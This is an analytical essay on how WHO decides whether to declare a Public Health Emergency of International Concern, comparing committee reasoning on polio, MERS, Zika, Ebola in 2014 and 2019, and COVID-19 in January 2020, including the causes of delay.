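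The risk to international traffic is especially hard to interpret. If other countries seem likely to close their borders, that could be a reason to declare an emergency, because WHO could then formally advise them not to. It could also be a reason to wait, because a declaration might frighten them into closing. Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees*, argue that the treaty gives committees no authority to weigh political and social consequences, and that they should keep to the technical evidence. This is a persuasive criticism of committees that withhold a declaration because they fear how governments will react. But it goes too far if it means ignoring trade altogether, which Article 12 requires the Director-General to consider.

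The invented pneumonia cluster easily passes the notification test, but whether it is a PHEIC is unclear. The unknown cause could be a new virus or a common one that the laboratory missed. The ferry worker may have infected people in other countries, but nobody knows how likely that is. A Director-General could either declare an emergency or wait for more tests without misreading the treaty.

### Why the treaty has no numerical threshold

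Neither test sets a minimum number of cases, deaths or countries. The best argument for leaving this open is that the drafters could not know what would be worth counting for a disease nobody had seen yet. The old Regulations used a fixed list of diseases, which was clear but did not include SARS.

Two outbreaks in May 2026 show how badly a simple numerical threshold could have worked. By 13 May, 11 people on the cruise ship *MV Hondius* had fallen ill with the Andes strain of hantavirus, and three had died. A few days later, WHO declared the PHEIC over Ebola, but it never declared one over the hantavirus. In *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?*, Craig, Sheel and colleagues (2026) put the early fatality rates at 27% for the hantavirus and 33% for Ebola, so a threshold based on fatality would hardly have separated them. A threshold based on suspected cases would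 have, because Ebola had many more, but that count is among the least reliable figures early in an outbreak.

Craig and colleagues think the outbreaks differed mainly in how far they could spread. People usually catch hantavirus from rodents and rarely pass it on. It had probably spread between people on the ship, since virus samples from several patients were nearly identical genetically. But person-to-person spread had never caused a sustained hantavirus epidemic. Ebola had already reached Kampala, a metropolitan area of 4.8 million people. It was also spreading through a conflict zone where health workers could not easily trace patients' contacts, and it may have gone undetected there for weeks.

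They also suggest that Ebola's reputation influenced the decision, though WHO did not give this as a reason. The West African epidemic of 2014–2016 killed more than 11,000 people and gave WHO strong reasons to act early the next time. If they are right, WHO could respond differently to two diseases that are equally likely to spread, because people remember one with more fear.

An open test is also hard for outsiders to check. In March 2020, *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, raised concerns that WHO had not properly interpreted and applied the legal criteria to COVID-19. Other writers have stretched the definition. BMJ Group's *Experts call for global collaboration to mitigate the harms of US policy* describes an argument that recent US government decisions met the criteria for a PHEIC because they had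 increased the risk of disease spreading internationally. WHO is very unlikely to accept this, but the treaty defines an event so broadly that the argument is not absurd.

### Polio, MERS and Zika

If the criteria have a settled meaning, committees should apply them roughly the same way to different diseases. Polio, MERS and Zika are a good test because they have little in common.

Polio was an old disease with an effective vaccine. Transmission was low in 2012 and early 2013 but rose quickly in late 2013 and into 2014. At its meeting on 28 and 29 April 2014, the Emergency Committee found that the outbreak satisfied every condition for a PHEIC. In later meetings, the committee justified keeping the emergency in place partly on the grounds that polio was close to eradication, which made the situation "extraordinary". A few cases of polio could therefore count for more than thousands of cases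 of a disease that was not close to eradication.

WHO received the first notification of MERS, a disease caused by a new coronavirus, on 22 September 2012. The Emergency Committee did not meet until 9 July 2013, when it asked for more information and agreed to reconvene eight days later. It met ten times, up to September 2015, and never advised a declaration. In 2015 South Korea had 186 confirmed cases and 38 deaths, the largest outbreak outside the Middle East. At its final meeting the committee called for international collaboration and warned that the world would "remain at significant risk for further outbreaks" until control improved, but it never described the event as extraordinary.

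The committee did not advise a declaration, mainly because MERS was not spreading steadily from person to person and outbreaks were mostly confined to hospitals. These reasons are sensible, because hospitals can stop such outbreaks with better infection control. MERS also never became a pandemic, but it could still have met the definition, which requires only a risk to other states and the potential need for a coordinated response.

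Zika was already in 25 countries in the Americas when the committee met on 1 February 2016. The committee recommended declaring an emergency over the neurological disorders and birth defects that seemed to accompany the virus, not over Zika infection itself. Mullen and colleagues found that the committee's first statement did not describe the event as extraordinary, mention a risk to other states or call for a coordinated international response. The committee first indicated that the unexplained link between the virus and these conditions was what had made the event extraordinary in November 2016, at the meeting that ended the emergency.

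Each decision is defensible by itself, but all three are hard to derive from one reading of the treaty. Gaps in knowledge helped Zika count as extraordinary, while MERS, a new and often fatal coronavirus with many unknowns, did not qualify. Committees also treated mass gatherings differently. The polio committee cited the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, as a reason to continue the emergency. The MERS committee did not cite it as adding to the risk of spread, even though researchers had first isolated the virus from a patient in Saudi Arabia. The Zika committee discussed the 2016 Olympics but concluded that the added risk would be negligible with proper precautions.

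### Studies of the committees' reasoning

Mullen and colleagues collected all 66 statements that WHO published after Emergency Committee meetings through January 2020. The meetings concerned nine events, and a third of them were about polio. They noted which of the three parts of the definition each statement used and how the committee explained them. They also recorded other reasons, such as spread within communities, a threat to eradication or a difficult setting for the response.

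Committees did not always require all three parts before advising a declaration, and sometimes they advised against one when the parts seemed to be present. In 2016 the yellow fever committee acknowledged a risk to other states and a need for more international support, but did not recommend a PHEIC. Some committees treated the need for international coordination as a reason to declare, but the committee for a small Ebola outbreak in Congo in 2018 thought the existing response made a declaration unnecessary. Committees also disagreed on whether a disease had to have already crossed a border or only had to be likely to. The treaty requires only a risk of spread, and Mullen and colleagues argue that waiting for spread to happen would defeat the treaty's purpose.

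The study may understate how closely some committees followed the treaty. It left out press conferences, where the Director-General and the committee's chair often explained more, so a condition missing from a statement may still have come up in the discussion. It also looked for statements that an international response was required, whereas under the treaty, an event need only "potentially" require one.

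Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein (2025), in *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, extended the analysis to 101 statements about ten events, ending in November 2023. They drew their categories from the texts instead of starting with the three criteria. One author coded the statements, and the whole team agreed on the themes. They also found inconsistent reasoning, but thought the explanations had improved. The average statement grew from 1,020 words before COVID-19 to 2,992 words afterwards, with more data and more discussion of disagreements among members.

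The two teams read the first H1N1 statement from 2009 differently, although it is only 217 words long. Mullen and colleagues concluded that the committee had found all three conditions met, while Hemmat and colleagues found no explicit mention of the event being extraordinary. Part of the measured inconsistency may therefore depend on how much a reader infers. Hemmat and colleagues also see a contradiction in WHO declaring a PHEIC while leaving the influenza phase at 3. This is a weak example of inconsistency because the phases had a separate test.

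Both teams want WHO to adopt a standard interpretation of the criteria. Mullen and colleagues want every committee to go through the three parts in turn, give its evidence for each and include members with legal expertise. Hemmat and colleagues add that committees sometimes replace "extraordinary" with "unusual or unexpected", a standard from Annex 2 that is easier to meet. For example, the COVID-19 committee said the disease was no longer "unusual or unexpected" when it advised ending that emergency in 2023. The Director-General must consider Annex 2 before declaring a PHEIC, but the 2024 amendments do not include it among the factors for ending one.

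A standard interpretation would make decisions easier to compare, but it would not necessarily make people agree. According to Hemmat and colleagues, the mpox committee of 2022 was the first to discuss all three criteria clearly and in substance. Its members were still divided, and the Director-General applied the same criteria and reached a different conclusion from the committee. At the committee's third meeting, some members argued that the criteria were not "adequate" for the decision.

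## Ebola in 2014 and 2019 and the reasons for delay

WHO declared emergencies over Ebola in August 2014 and July 2019, both times long after people inside or outside the organization had begun to argue for a declaration. In 2014 the Emergency Committee first met more than four months after Guinea announced its outbreak. In the epidemic that began in eastern Congo in 2018, the committee first met within three months, but it advised against a declaration three times. The legal criteria explain only part of these delays. Officials also feared what a declaration would do to the affected countries and, in 2014, how governments there would react.

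### West Africa, from the first case to the declaration

The first known patient was a small boy in Meliandou, a village in the forests of southern Guinea, who died in late December 2013. The virus also killed his sister, mother and grandmother, and infected staff at the hospital where the grandmother had gone for treatment. According to *Protecting Humanity from Future Health Crises* (2016), the report of a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General, a team of local health workers investigated the deaths at the end of January but did not recognise the disease. Ebola had never been found in Guinea, and local officials suspected cholera or Lassa fever, which were common there.

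On 13 March 2014, Guinea's health ministry asked for help from WHO and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). According to *Learning from Ebola Virus*, the reports often mentioned hiccups, which are common in Ebola but do not fit cholera or Lassa fever, and MSF was isolating patients before any laboratory had identified the virus. On 21 March, a laboratory in Lyon identified the deadliest kind of Ebola. Guinea declared the outbreak on 22 March, and WHO announced it the next day.

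| Date in 2014 | Event | Cases so far | Deaths so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–23 March | Guinea and WHO announce the outbreak | 49 | 29 |
| Mid-April | A scientist in WHO's Africa office asks Geneva for reinforcements | Over 160 | At least 100 |
| 10 June | WHO officials advise Chan against a declaration | Over 425 | Over 200 |
| End of June | MSF has warned that the epidemic is out of control | 779 | Over 450 |
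| End of July | The virus has reached Nigeria | 1,609 | Over 800 |
| 8 August | Chan declares a PHEIC | Over 1,700 | Nearly 1,000 |
| End of August | The virus is spreading in three capitals | 3,707 | Over 1,800 |

These counts include suspected cases, and sources disagree even about the first days. *Between Securitisation and Neglect* (Honigsbaum, 2017), a history that draws on internal documents and interviews, gives 111 suspected cases and 79 deaths for 24 March, more than twice the UN panel's figures. That day, WHO officials recommended making the outbreak a grade 2 emergency on WHO's internal scale for allocating staff and money, which is unrelated to a PHEIC. Grade 2 allowed WHO to send experts to Guinea without alarming the country's trading partners.

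There were already signs that this outbreak was unusual. According to *Emails* (Cheng and Satter, 2015), an Associated Press investigation based on leaked WHO documents, WHO's Africa director received a memo on 25 March saying that health workers were dying, panic was setting in, and infections had been reported in Liberia and Sierra Leone. The virus also appeared to have reached Conakry, Guinea's capital.

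On 31 March MSF called the epidemic unprecedented because the cases were so widely scattered. WHO spokesman Gregory Hartl told reporters in early April that the outbreak was no different from earlier ones. On Twitter he asked whether his critics wanted to disrupt a region's economic life because of 130 suspected and confirmed cases. WHO itself used the word "unprecedented" at a press conference later that month, but no international mobilisation followed, according to WHO's *Report of the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel* (2015). Six outside experts wrote the report under Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam.

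In mid-April Jean-Bosco Ndihokubwayo, an Ebola expert in WHO's Africa office, wrote to headquarters in Geneva that "what we see is the tip of an iceberg" and asked for half a dozen experienced responders. Many health workers at Conakry's Donka Hospital had been exposed to the virus. Pierre Formenty, the Ebola specialist WHO sent to Guinea, found patients all over the city with no known link to other cases and concluded that part of the epidemic was hidden.

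MSF issued its second major warning in June, saying that the epidemic was out of control in all three countries. In late July a man who had caught the virus in Liberia flew to Nigeria and died there. Chan raised the internal grade to 3, the highest. On 30 July MSF's international president, Joanne Liu, told Chan in Geneva that she had the authority to declare an emergency and should use it. The Emergency Committee met for the first time on 6 and 7 August and unanimously advised declaring an emergency, which Chan did on 8 August.

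The Nigerian case was by itself a good reason for WHO to act, because it showed that an air passenger could carry the virus to one of Africa's largest cities. American and Spanish patients had been flown home only days before the declaration, so WHO can seem to have acted once rich countries felt threatened.

### What the leaked documents show

Chan said publicly that the epidemic had taken the world by surprise, and that the first sign of a possible global emergency was the Nigerian case in late July. Documents obtained by Cheng and Satter show that senior officials in Geneva had discussed an emergency almost two months earlier.

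On 4 June 2014 the WHO scientist Lucien Manga wrote to Sylvie Briand, who ran the department for pandemic and epidemic diseases, that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an international emergency. Briand argued against it. She saw a declaration as a last resort and thought other diplomatic means might work better for the time being. In a passage that Honigsbaum quotes, she explained that a declaration would oblige WHO to make recommendations, and that "these risk hurting the country without helping public health".

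On 10 June Briand, her superior Keiji Fukuda and others sent Chan a memo. They expected that cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau, which fairly clearly describes a risk to other states. Yet they advised that declaring an emergency, or even convening the committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act" and might make the affected countries less willing to cooperate. They wanted WHO to treat the outbreak as a matter for the subregion.

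The advice not to convene the committee may have mattered more than the advice not to declare an emergency, because it left a few officials to settle the question privately. If the committee had met in June, its members might have agreed with Briand, but outside experts would have examined the evidence and WHO would have had to publish their reasons.

WHO spokeswoman Margaret Harris called the accusation "categorically untrue", according to KFF's *WHO Denies Accusations It Delayed Declaring Ebola A Public Health Emergency*. She said that "political considerations did not play a role" and that journalists had misinterpreted the documents (CTV News). WHO added that people often confuse an emergency declaration with the agency's work on the ground, and that it had mounted a strong response from March.

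Briand admitted that WHO had made wrong decisions but said that postponing the alert made sense at the time, because an alert could have had catastrophic economic consequences. For a developing country, she said, a declaration was "sort of a death warrant you're signing". Bruce Aylward, who led WHO's Ebola response, said that when the declaration came, many people reacted by wanting to restrict travel instead of sending help.

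The denial is hard to reconcile with the memo unless WHO did not consider economic harm or the reaction of governments political. Briand's defence is more plausible but more damaging, because it confirms that officials weighed those consequences. The documents are limited evidence because they are a selection and show what Chan's advisers told her, not why she decided as she did. But the Stocking panel, which interviewed senior WHO staff, also named "concerns about challenging governments" among the causes of the delay.

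### The causes of the delay and who blamed them

In May 2015 the Stocking panel wrote in an interim report that it was "still unclear" why warnings between May and July 2014 had not led to an adequate response (Medical Xpress, 2015). Its final report in July listed many causes but did not rank them. *Will Ebola change the game?* (Moon, Sridhar and colleagues, 2015) presented the conclusions of a second panel, convened by Harvard University and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. The UN panel followed in January 2016. According to *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016*, there were four such reviews, and all of them considered WHO's slow response a significant reason the outbreak was not contained.

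All three panels blamed weak surveillance. Guinea had ten doctors per 100,000 people, compared with 242 in the United States, and Liberia and Sierra Leone had even fewer. The Harvard and London panel thought that the lack of capacity to detect and report the disease had allowed it to grow into an international crisis. Weak surveillance explains well why nobody identified Ebola between December and March, but it explains much less about the following months, when WHO knew about the virus and its own experts were reporting that it had spread to several countries.

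The panels also agreed that affected governments had been reluctant to admit the extent of the problem. The UN panel found that authorities had played down the first reports for political reasons. Healio's *Experts advocate increased preparation, funding to reform global outbreak response* (2015) reports the Harvard and London panel's view that Guinean officials wanted to avoid panic and economic instability. The Stocking panel described initial denial in some places but called the economic concern "understandable".

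Guinea's health ministry, for example, reported only confirmed cases and deaths to WHO, leaving out suspected and probable ones. Formenty wrote that it did so to reassure foreigners working in the mining industry, the country's main source of foreign currency. Another worry was the annual pilgrimage to Mecca in October, because new Saudi travel restrictions would have been a political problem for the government of a mostly Muslim country. In June WHO sent Briand to Guinea to ask for more openness, and the government complained publicly that WHO was publishing figures that conflicted with its own. A government spokesman later denied that Guinea had ever tried to hide the scale of the outbreak.

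Guinea had reason to be afraid, since more than 40 countries went beyond WHO's advice and significantly restricted travel or trade with the affected region. The Stocking panel concluded that this discouraged honest reporting, and it asked the committee due to review the Regulations' performance in the epidemic to examine possible sanctions. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) disagreed. It described the rules on travel and trade as one part of a political bargain that also requires affected countries and WHO to do their duty, and argued that other states would not accept punishment for breaking a bargain that West African countries and WHO had already failed to keep.

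WHO's deference to governments is a separate cause of delay, because a government can only keep an outbreak quiet if WHO cooperates. Marc Poncin, who led MSF's mission in Guinea, complained that WHO officials kept contradicting his group's warnings, which pleased a government that did not want to frighten investors. Oyewale Tomori, a former WHO employee and a member of the Ebola Emergency Committee, said that WHO tended to reward staff who deferred to local authorities. Charities told the Stocking panel that WHO had been too close to some governments, and the panel wanted WHO's country representatives to have "an independent voice". The Harvard and London panel proposed a politically protected committee that would make declarations itself. CIDRAP's *Ebola review calls for reforms to boost global outbreak response* reports that the panel also wanted the next Director-General to be able to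 challenge even the most powerful governments.

The emails show that senior staff in Africa proposed the declaration in June and that headquarters argued against it. Ndihokubwayo's request for reinforcements also came from WHO's Africa office. Many accounts place the deference mainly in that office, but the emails do not support this for the declaration itself. The Stocking panel found that experienced staff in both places had sent warnings, which either did not reach senior leaders or did not impress them. It blamed a culture in which staff could not openly challenge their superiors, and wrote that a declaration takes "independent and courageous decision-making", which it found absent in the early months.

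Budget cuts shrank WHO's outbreak department by about 20% in 2013, and the core emergency team for the whole African region had fewer than ten people. *Toward a Common Secure Future*, a comparison of the reviews, puts the earlier cuts to WHO's emergency response unit at nearly two-thirds. WHO was also dealing with polio and MERS, and at a meeting on 2 June one of its scientists warned that the agency was "overwhelmed with outbreaks". The Stocking panel blamed member states, which had frozen their regular contributions for years, and the UN panel asked them to pay at least 10% more.

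Lack of money helps explain why WHO sent only 38 people to Guinea in March and why some of them knew little about Ebola. Briand said of WHO, "We're not made for operations" (Associated Press' *WHO denies politics swayed Ebola emergency declaration* (2015)). But a committee can meet by telephone at almost no cost, as it had in 2009. A poor organization arguably has more reason to declare early, because it needs more outside help.

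Among the reasons for delay, the Stocking panel also listed the criticism WHO had received for declaring a PHEIC over H1N1 influenza. This is plausible, since Chan and Fukuda had both been in charge in 2009 and *Learning from Ebola Virus* mentions that people had accused Chan of alarmism. However, the messages that Cheng and Satter quote do not refer to 2009, and the panel gave the point only one clause. The UN panel drew a different lesson from the 2009 pandemic, blaming governments for ignoring the reforms that the Fineberg review had recommended, many of which it had to recommend again.

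Honigsbaum thinks these explanations, which focus on leadership and structure, miss a simpler one. Most experts in early 2014 did not expect Ebola to cause a large epidemic. The UN panel counted 24 outbreaks between 1976 and 2012, the largest of which had infected 425 people. David Heymann, a veteran of several Ebola outbreaks who later sat on the Harvard and London panel, said in May 2014 that the virus was too virulent to keep spreading if hospitals followed proper hygiene. Pierre Rollin of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention returned from Conakry that month believing cases had peaked.

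This is a good explanation for April and May, and the Stocking panel partly accepted it. It fits June less well. By then the epidemic had passed the old record, and the officials who wrote to Chan expected it to spread further. They advised against a declaration because they thought it would do harm.

### Eastern Congo, 2018 and 2019

On 1 August 2018, Congo announced a new Ebola outbreak in the north-eastern province of North Kivu, which became the second largest on record at the time. Many of the problems of 2014 were absent. The government reported the outbreak quickly, WHO had a new emergency programme, and responders had an effective experimental vaccine from the first weeks. But armed groups were fighting in the area, and attacks on health workers repeatedly interrupted the response.

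| Emergency Committee meeting | Cases so far | Deaths so far | Advice | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2018 | Over 200 | Over 130 | No PHEIC | No spread abroad; a rapid response that seemed likely to succeed |
| 12 April 2019 | About 1,200 | About 750 | No PHEIC | No spread abroad; no added benefit from a declaration |
| 14 June 2019 | About 2,100 | About 1,400 | No PHEIC | Formal recommendations would not improve the response |
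| 17 July 2019 | About 2,500 | Nearly 1,700 | PHEIC | A case in Goma; a year of spread; the need for a stronger response |

The absence of cases abroad was a weak reason for delay in October and April, because the treaty requires only a risk of international spread, and WHO rated the risk to neighbouring countries as very high. In early 2019, Lawrence Gostin, a professor of health law at Georgetown University, and several colleagues publicly urged WHO to declare an emergency.

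In June the virus crossed a border when members of a family travelled from Congo to Uganda and fell ill there. The committee now accepted that the event was extraordinary and that there was a risk of international spread. It still advised against a declaration because it did not think temporary recommendations would improve the response. Its acting chair, the Norwegian epidemiologist Preben Aavitsland, said there was nothing to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose. The committee worried that other countries would close their borders or stop flights, which would hurt Congo's economy and make it harder to get staff and supplies into the area.

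In mid-July a laboratory confirmed a case in Goma, a city on the Rwandan border with almost two million people and an international airport. The committee met three days later and advised declaring an emergency, and Tedros did so the same day. He and the committee asked all countries to keep their borders open.

### Whether fear of border closures is a lawful reason

The treaty partly supports the committee's caution in June 2019, because its purpose includes protecting traffic and trade, and it requires the Director-General to consider the risk to them. The experience of 2014 gave evidence of that risk. A Director-General who expects a declaration to cut off medical supplies to an outbreak zone could reasonably argue that ignoring this effect would defeat the treaty's purpose.

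The definition of a PHEIC supported a declaration. It covers events that may require a coordinated international response, and by June 2019 such a response had been under way for ten months. The committee in effect applied a different test, whether a declaration would improve that response. Mullen and colleagues' objection to weighing political and social consequences also applies here. WHO's power to ask governments to reconsider border closures is weak, but withholding a declaration does not strengthen it.

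Fear of border closures seems to be a factor the Director-General may lawfully consider in a doubtful case, but a poor reason to deny that an emergency exists when the event clearly fits the definition. The committee's change of mind supports this. Closures were at least as likely in July as in June, since Goma lies on a busy border crossing, yet the committee advised a declaration in July. If the risk of closures had legally barred a declaration in June, the case in Goma could not have removed that bar.

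There is also a practical objection to waiting. If WHO declares an emergency only when it no longer expects governments to overreact, governments will come to see a declaration as a sign that the situation is desperate, which gives them more reason to overreact. Briand's description of an alert as a "last resort" would tend to reinforce that view.

### What an earlier declaration could have changed

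Ashish Jha, who directed the Harvard Global Health Institute, called the delay in 2014 WHO's "most egregious failure" and its cost "enormous" (The Week's *Ebola crisis*). The UN panel believed that faster detection and quicker international action could have contained the disease and saved thousands of lives, in a passage quoted by the O'Neill Institute (2016). By the end, at least 28,646 people had caught the virus and 11,323 had died, according to Hoffman (2016), in *How many people must die from pandemics before the world learns?*

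From early June to mid-September, national case numbers doubled every 16 to 30 days (*Understanding Ebola*). The 64 days between Briand's reply to Manga and the declaration were long enough for two to four doublings, and reported cases in the region grew about fourfold in that time. A response that began in early June would therefore have faced an epidemic about a quarter of the size, with far fewer patients to isolate and contacts to trace.

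The number of Ebola cases that an earlier declaration would have prevented depends on how quickly it would have brought beds, staff and money. *Measuring the impact of Ebola control measures in Sierra Leone* (Kucharski et al., 2015) uses a mathematical model to estimate that the extra treatment beds introduced there from September 2014 prevented about 57,000 cases by early February 2015, and that introducing them a month earlier would have prevented another 12,500. The 12,500 figure applies to a declaration made a month earlier only if that declaration would also have brought the beds a month earlier.

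Some evidence suggests that an earlier declaration would have brought help sooner. Several countries made large commitments after the declaration on 8 August. The United States ordered up to 3,000 troops to the region, Britain and France promised to build clinics, and Cuba sent more than 400 health workers. But the effect was not immediate. Cases more than doubled during August, and the UN did not set up its emergency mission until 19 September. These governments were also reacting to the deaths and to the first patients in their own hospitals, so a declaration in June, with fewer than 500 cases, might have drawn a smaller response.

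An earlier declaration would probably have helped less in Congo, because vaccine, money and several hundred international staff were already there when the committee first met. Weekly new cases peaked in April 2019, three months before the declaration, and about 950 of the epidemic's 3,470 cases came after it. More money would probably have helped, and the committee complained in July that donors had been slow to provide it. But a declaration could not have stopped the attacks on clinics or persuaded frightened families to bring in sick relatives.

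## January 2020 and the divided committee

The Emergency Committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 January 2020, 22 days after WHO learned of the outbreak and far sooner than in the Ebola epidemic of 2014. But this time WHO depended on the affected country for nearly all its information, and Chinese officials withheld a good deal of what they knew. The committee split on 22 and 23 January, and Tedros declared a PHEIC on 30 January.

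Two sources cover the month in particular detail. Kang's *China Confronts COVID-19* (2021) collects Associated Press investigations that drew on leaked Chinese documents and recordings of WHO's internal meetings. *COVID-19* (2021) is the report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. The panel read WHO's internal correspondence and interviewed officials in China and elsewhere.

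| Date | Known to officials or laboratories in China | What WHO knew | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | Most of the genome of a new virus resembling SARS | A cluster of pneumonia in Wuhan | 27 cases of unknown cause |
| 3–5 January | The full genome, from three state laboratories | 44 cases, no deaths; no genome | The cluster, but not the genome |
| 11–12 January | A first death on 9 January | The genome, once a Shanghai team had published it | The genome and the first death |
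| 13–15 January | Spread between people is possible; regions must prepare for a pandemic | A case in Thailand; "no clear evidence" of spread between people | 41 confirmed cases in China, one in Thailand |
| 20–21 January | Spread between people, including to health workers | Over a dozen infected doctors and nurses; no data on who infected whom | China confirms spread between people |
| 23 January | Up to four generations of cases in Wuhan | 557 confirmed cases, 17 deaths | Wuhan closes; the count reaches 830 cases and 25 deaths |
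| 30 January | 7,711 confirmed and 12,167 suspected cases, 170 deaths | The same figures, and 83 cases in 18 other countries | The same figures; WHO declares a PHEIC |

### From the first reports to 20 January

On 30 December the health commission of Wuhan, a city of 11 million people in central China, sent its hospitals two urgent notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause. Internet users leaked them within minutes. WHO heard about the outbreak the next day, when Taiwan's disease control agency wrote to ask about it, WHO's monitoring system picked up a translated news report, and WHO's office in China saw a public bulletin from the Wuhan commission.

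None of these was a notification from the Chinese government. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* concludes that China may have failed in its duty to notify WHO on its own initiative. WHO asked China for information on 1 January because of the unofficial reports, and China replied on 3 January. Whether the reply met the treaty's 24-hour deadline depends on which request counts. Michael Ryan, WHO's head of emergencies, said that WHO formally asked for verification on 1 January, while the Independent Panel gives the date as 3 January.

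Chinese scientists identified the virus quickly, and by 5 January three state laboratories had decoded its full genome. But on 3 January the National Health Commission, China's top health authority, had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. Officials later said they wanted to keep the samples safe and have several laboratories check the result. A Shanghai team under the virologist Zhang Yongzhen had also sequenced the virus, and on 5 January it warned the commission that the virus was similar to SARS and likely infectious. The same day, WHO relied on preliminary information from China to announce that there was no evidence of significant transmission between people.

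Zhang's team published the genome without authorization on 11 January. Government laboratories released their own sequences by the next day, and the authorities temporarily closed Zhang's laboratory. The delay had already held up scientists abroad. In Thailand, airport officers had stopped a sick traveller from Wuhan on 8 January, and a university laboratory had part of the virus's genome a day later. The laboratory could not confirm that it was the Wuhan virus until Zhang's sequence appeared.

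China reported no new cases between 5 and 17 January, although later data showed that hundreds of people had caught the virus. Officials confirmed a case only after a Beijing laboratory had sequenced a sample. Investigators looked for severely ill people who had visited a seafood market linked to many of the first patients, so they missed mild cases and people with no connection to the market. The authorities had also punished eight doctors for "rumor-mongering", which discouraged others from reporting. According to Kang, the lack of newly reported cases helped persuade some researchers at China's disease control agency that the virus did not spread easily between people.

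The Thai case, made public on 13 January, changed minds in Beijing. The next day Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. A memo of the meeting shows that officials thought human-to-human transmission was possible and ordered every region to prepare for a pandemic. On 15 January a senior official at the disease control agency told state television that the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission was low.

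WHO's messages on 14 January were confusing. Maria Van Kerkhove, its technical lead for the outbreak, told reporters that limited spread between people was certainly possible. Hours later WHO tweeted that preliminary Chinese investigations had found "no clear evidence" of such spread. The tweet probably summarized fairly what China had told WHO, but its readers could not know how narrowly the investigators had searched.

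On 20 January the Chinese epidemiologist Zhong Nanshan confirmed on national television that the virus was spreading between people. Xi Jinping, China's president, made his first public comments on the outbreak the same day. By later estimates, more than 3,000 people had caught the virus in the six days since Ma's private warning. Some public health experts defended the delay. Ray Yip, a former head of the US disease control agency's China office, thought the government had acted decisively in private and that the delay was "not an unreasonable" one.

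### The committee's reasons on 23 January

Tedros convened 15 experts by teleconference on 22 January. They disagreed about whether the outbreak was a PHEIC, and advised that it was not. Chinese authorities then announced that they would shut down transport in Wuhan, and Tedros asked the committee to meet again the next day to consider this.

On 23 January Chinese officials reported fourth-generation cases in Wuhan, meaning the virus had passed from person to person at least three times in a row. There were second-generation cases elsewhere in China. A quarter of the confirmed cases were severe, and 4% of the patients had died. According to a preliminary estimate, each infected person was passing the virus to between 1.4 and 2.5 others. Any figure above one means an outbreak will grow unless something changes.

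These facts favoured a declaration. The committee's statement, published by WHO (2020), gives much less detail about the case against it. The source of the virus was unknown and the extent of human-to-human transmission was still unclear. Several members thought it was too early to declare a PHEIC because of its "restrictive and binary nature", and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. Members also knew that China had just taken very strong measures, and they may have wanted to see whether these would work.

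The absence of transmission abroad very likely influenced the decision, although the statement does not give it as a reason. Tedros told reporters that the outbreak was "an emergency in China" but not yet a global one, according to Healio's *WHO* (2020). WHO's *Archived* (2020), a timeline from that April, notes that the committee met again only two days after the first reports of human-to-human transmission outside China. When the committee advised a declaration on 30 January, it cited this transmission along with the growing number of cases and affected countries, so the spread abroad was probably one important reason among several.

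As with Ebola in 2018 and 2019, the absence of transmission abroad was a weak legal reason for waiting. The committee itself warned on 23 January that exported cases could appear in any country. It also called for an international mission to China and for screening of travellers leaving the affected provinces. The committee therefore came close to accepting two of the three parts of the definition, a risk to other states and a potential need for a coordinated response. The third is that the event must be extraordinary, which is hard to deny when a new virus had just led a government to close a city of 11 million people.

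It was also weak evidence that the virus was not spreading abroad. The Independent Panel notes that health services outside China at first tested only people who had symptoms and had recently been in Wuhan. This testing would rarely find anyone who had caught the virus in their own country.

The members who wanted to wait still had a reasonable case. China had publicly confirmed spread between people only two days before they first met, and some of the figures were new to them. The alarm over MERS had passed without a pandemic. Even without a declaration, the committee urged all countries to prepare to find and isolate cases and trace their contacts, and it offered to meet again within about ten days.

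### Beijing and the declaration

On 28 January Tedros and Ryan met Xi in Beijing. Tedros's staff had given him a list of requests for information. Tom Grein, who led WHO's acute events team, told colleagues during the trip that "the floodgates" might open or there might be no communication at all. China agreed to admit an international team of experts, which began work on 16 February.

The committee met again on 30 January. China's confirmed cases had increased almost fourteenfold in a week, although part of the increase may have come from wider testing. By one estimate that Kang cites, only one in 19 infected people in Wuhan had tested positive by the end of January. WHO reported 83 cases in 18 other countries, with no deaths. Seven of these patients had not travelled to China, and the virus had spread between people in three of the countries. (WHO's situation report for the day gives 82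 cases abroad, and the Independent Panel gives 98.)

This time the committee agreed that the outbreak was a PHEIC, and Tedros declared one the same day. In WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020), the committee asked people to see the declaration "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China". It recommended no restrictions on travel or trade. It also praised China for quickly identifying the virus and sharing its sequence, although WHO staff had complained in private that China was not doing so.

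### The evidence of Chinese influence

US President Donald Trump accused WHO of colluding with China to hide the extent of the outbreak, and announced in May 2020 that he was cutting ties with it. The recordings do not support the accusation. In the week of 6 January, Van Kerkhove told colleagues that WHO was working with "very minimal information". Gauden Galea, WHO's representative in China, complained that the government was giving WHO news "15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster. Ryan wanted to put more pressure on China because he feared a repeat of SARS. He said that two to three weeks into the event, WHO still had no breakdown of patients by age, sex or location.

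WHO officials declined to answer the Associated Press's questions without seeing transcripts or hearing the recordings, which the AP could not supply without endangering its sources. WHO said in a general statement that its staff had followed its rules, shared information with all member states equally and had "frank and forthright conversations with governments". It did not dispute any of the quotations there. China's foreign ministry called the report "totally untrue", according to KFF's *Reuters* (2020). As with the leaked Ebola emails of 2014, reporters chose the excerpts, which weakens the recordings as evidence. But several officials made the same complaint in different meetings, and the dates on which laboratories sequenced and published the genome support it.

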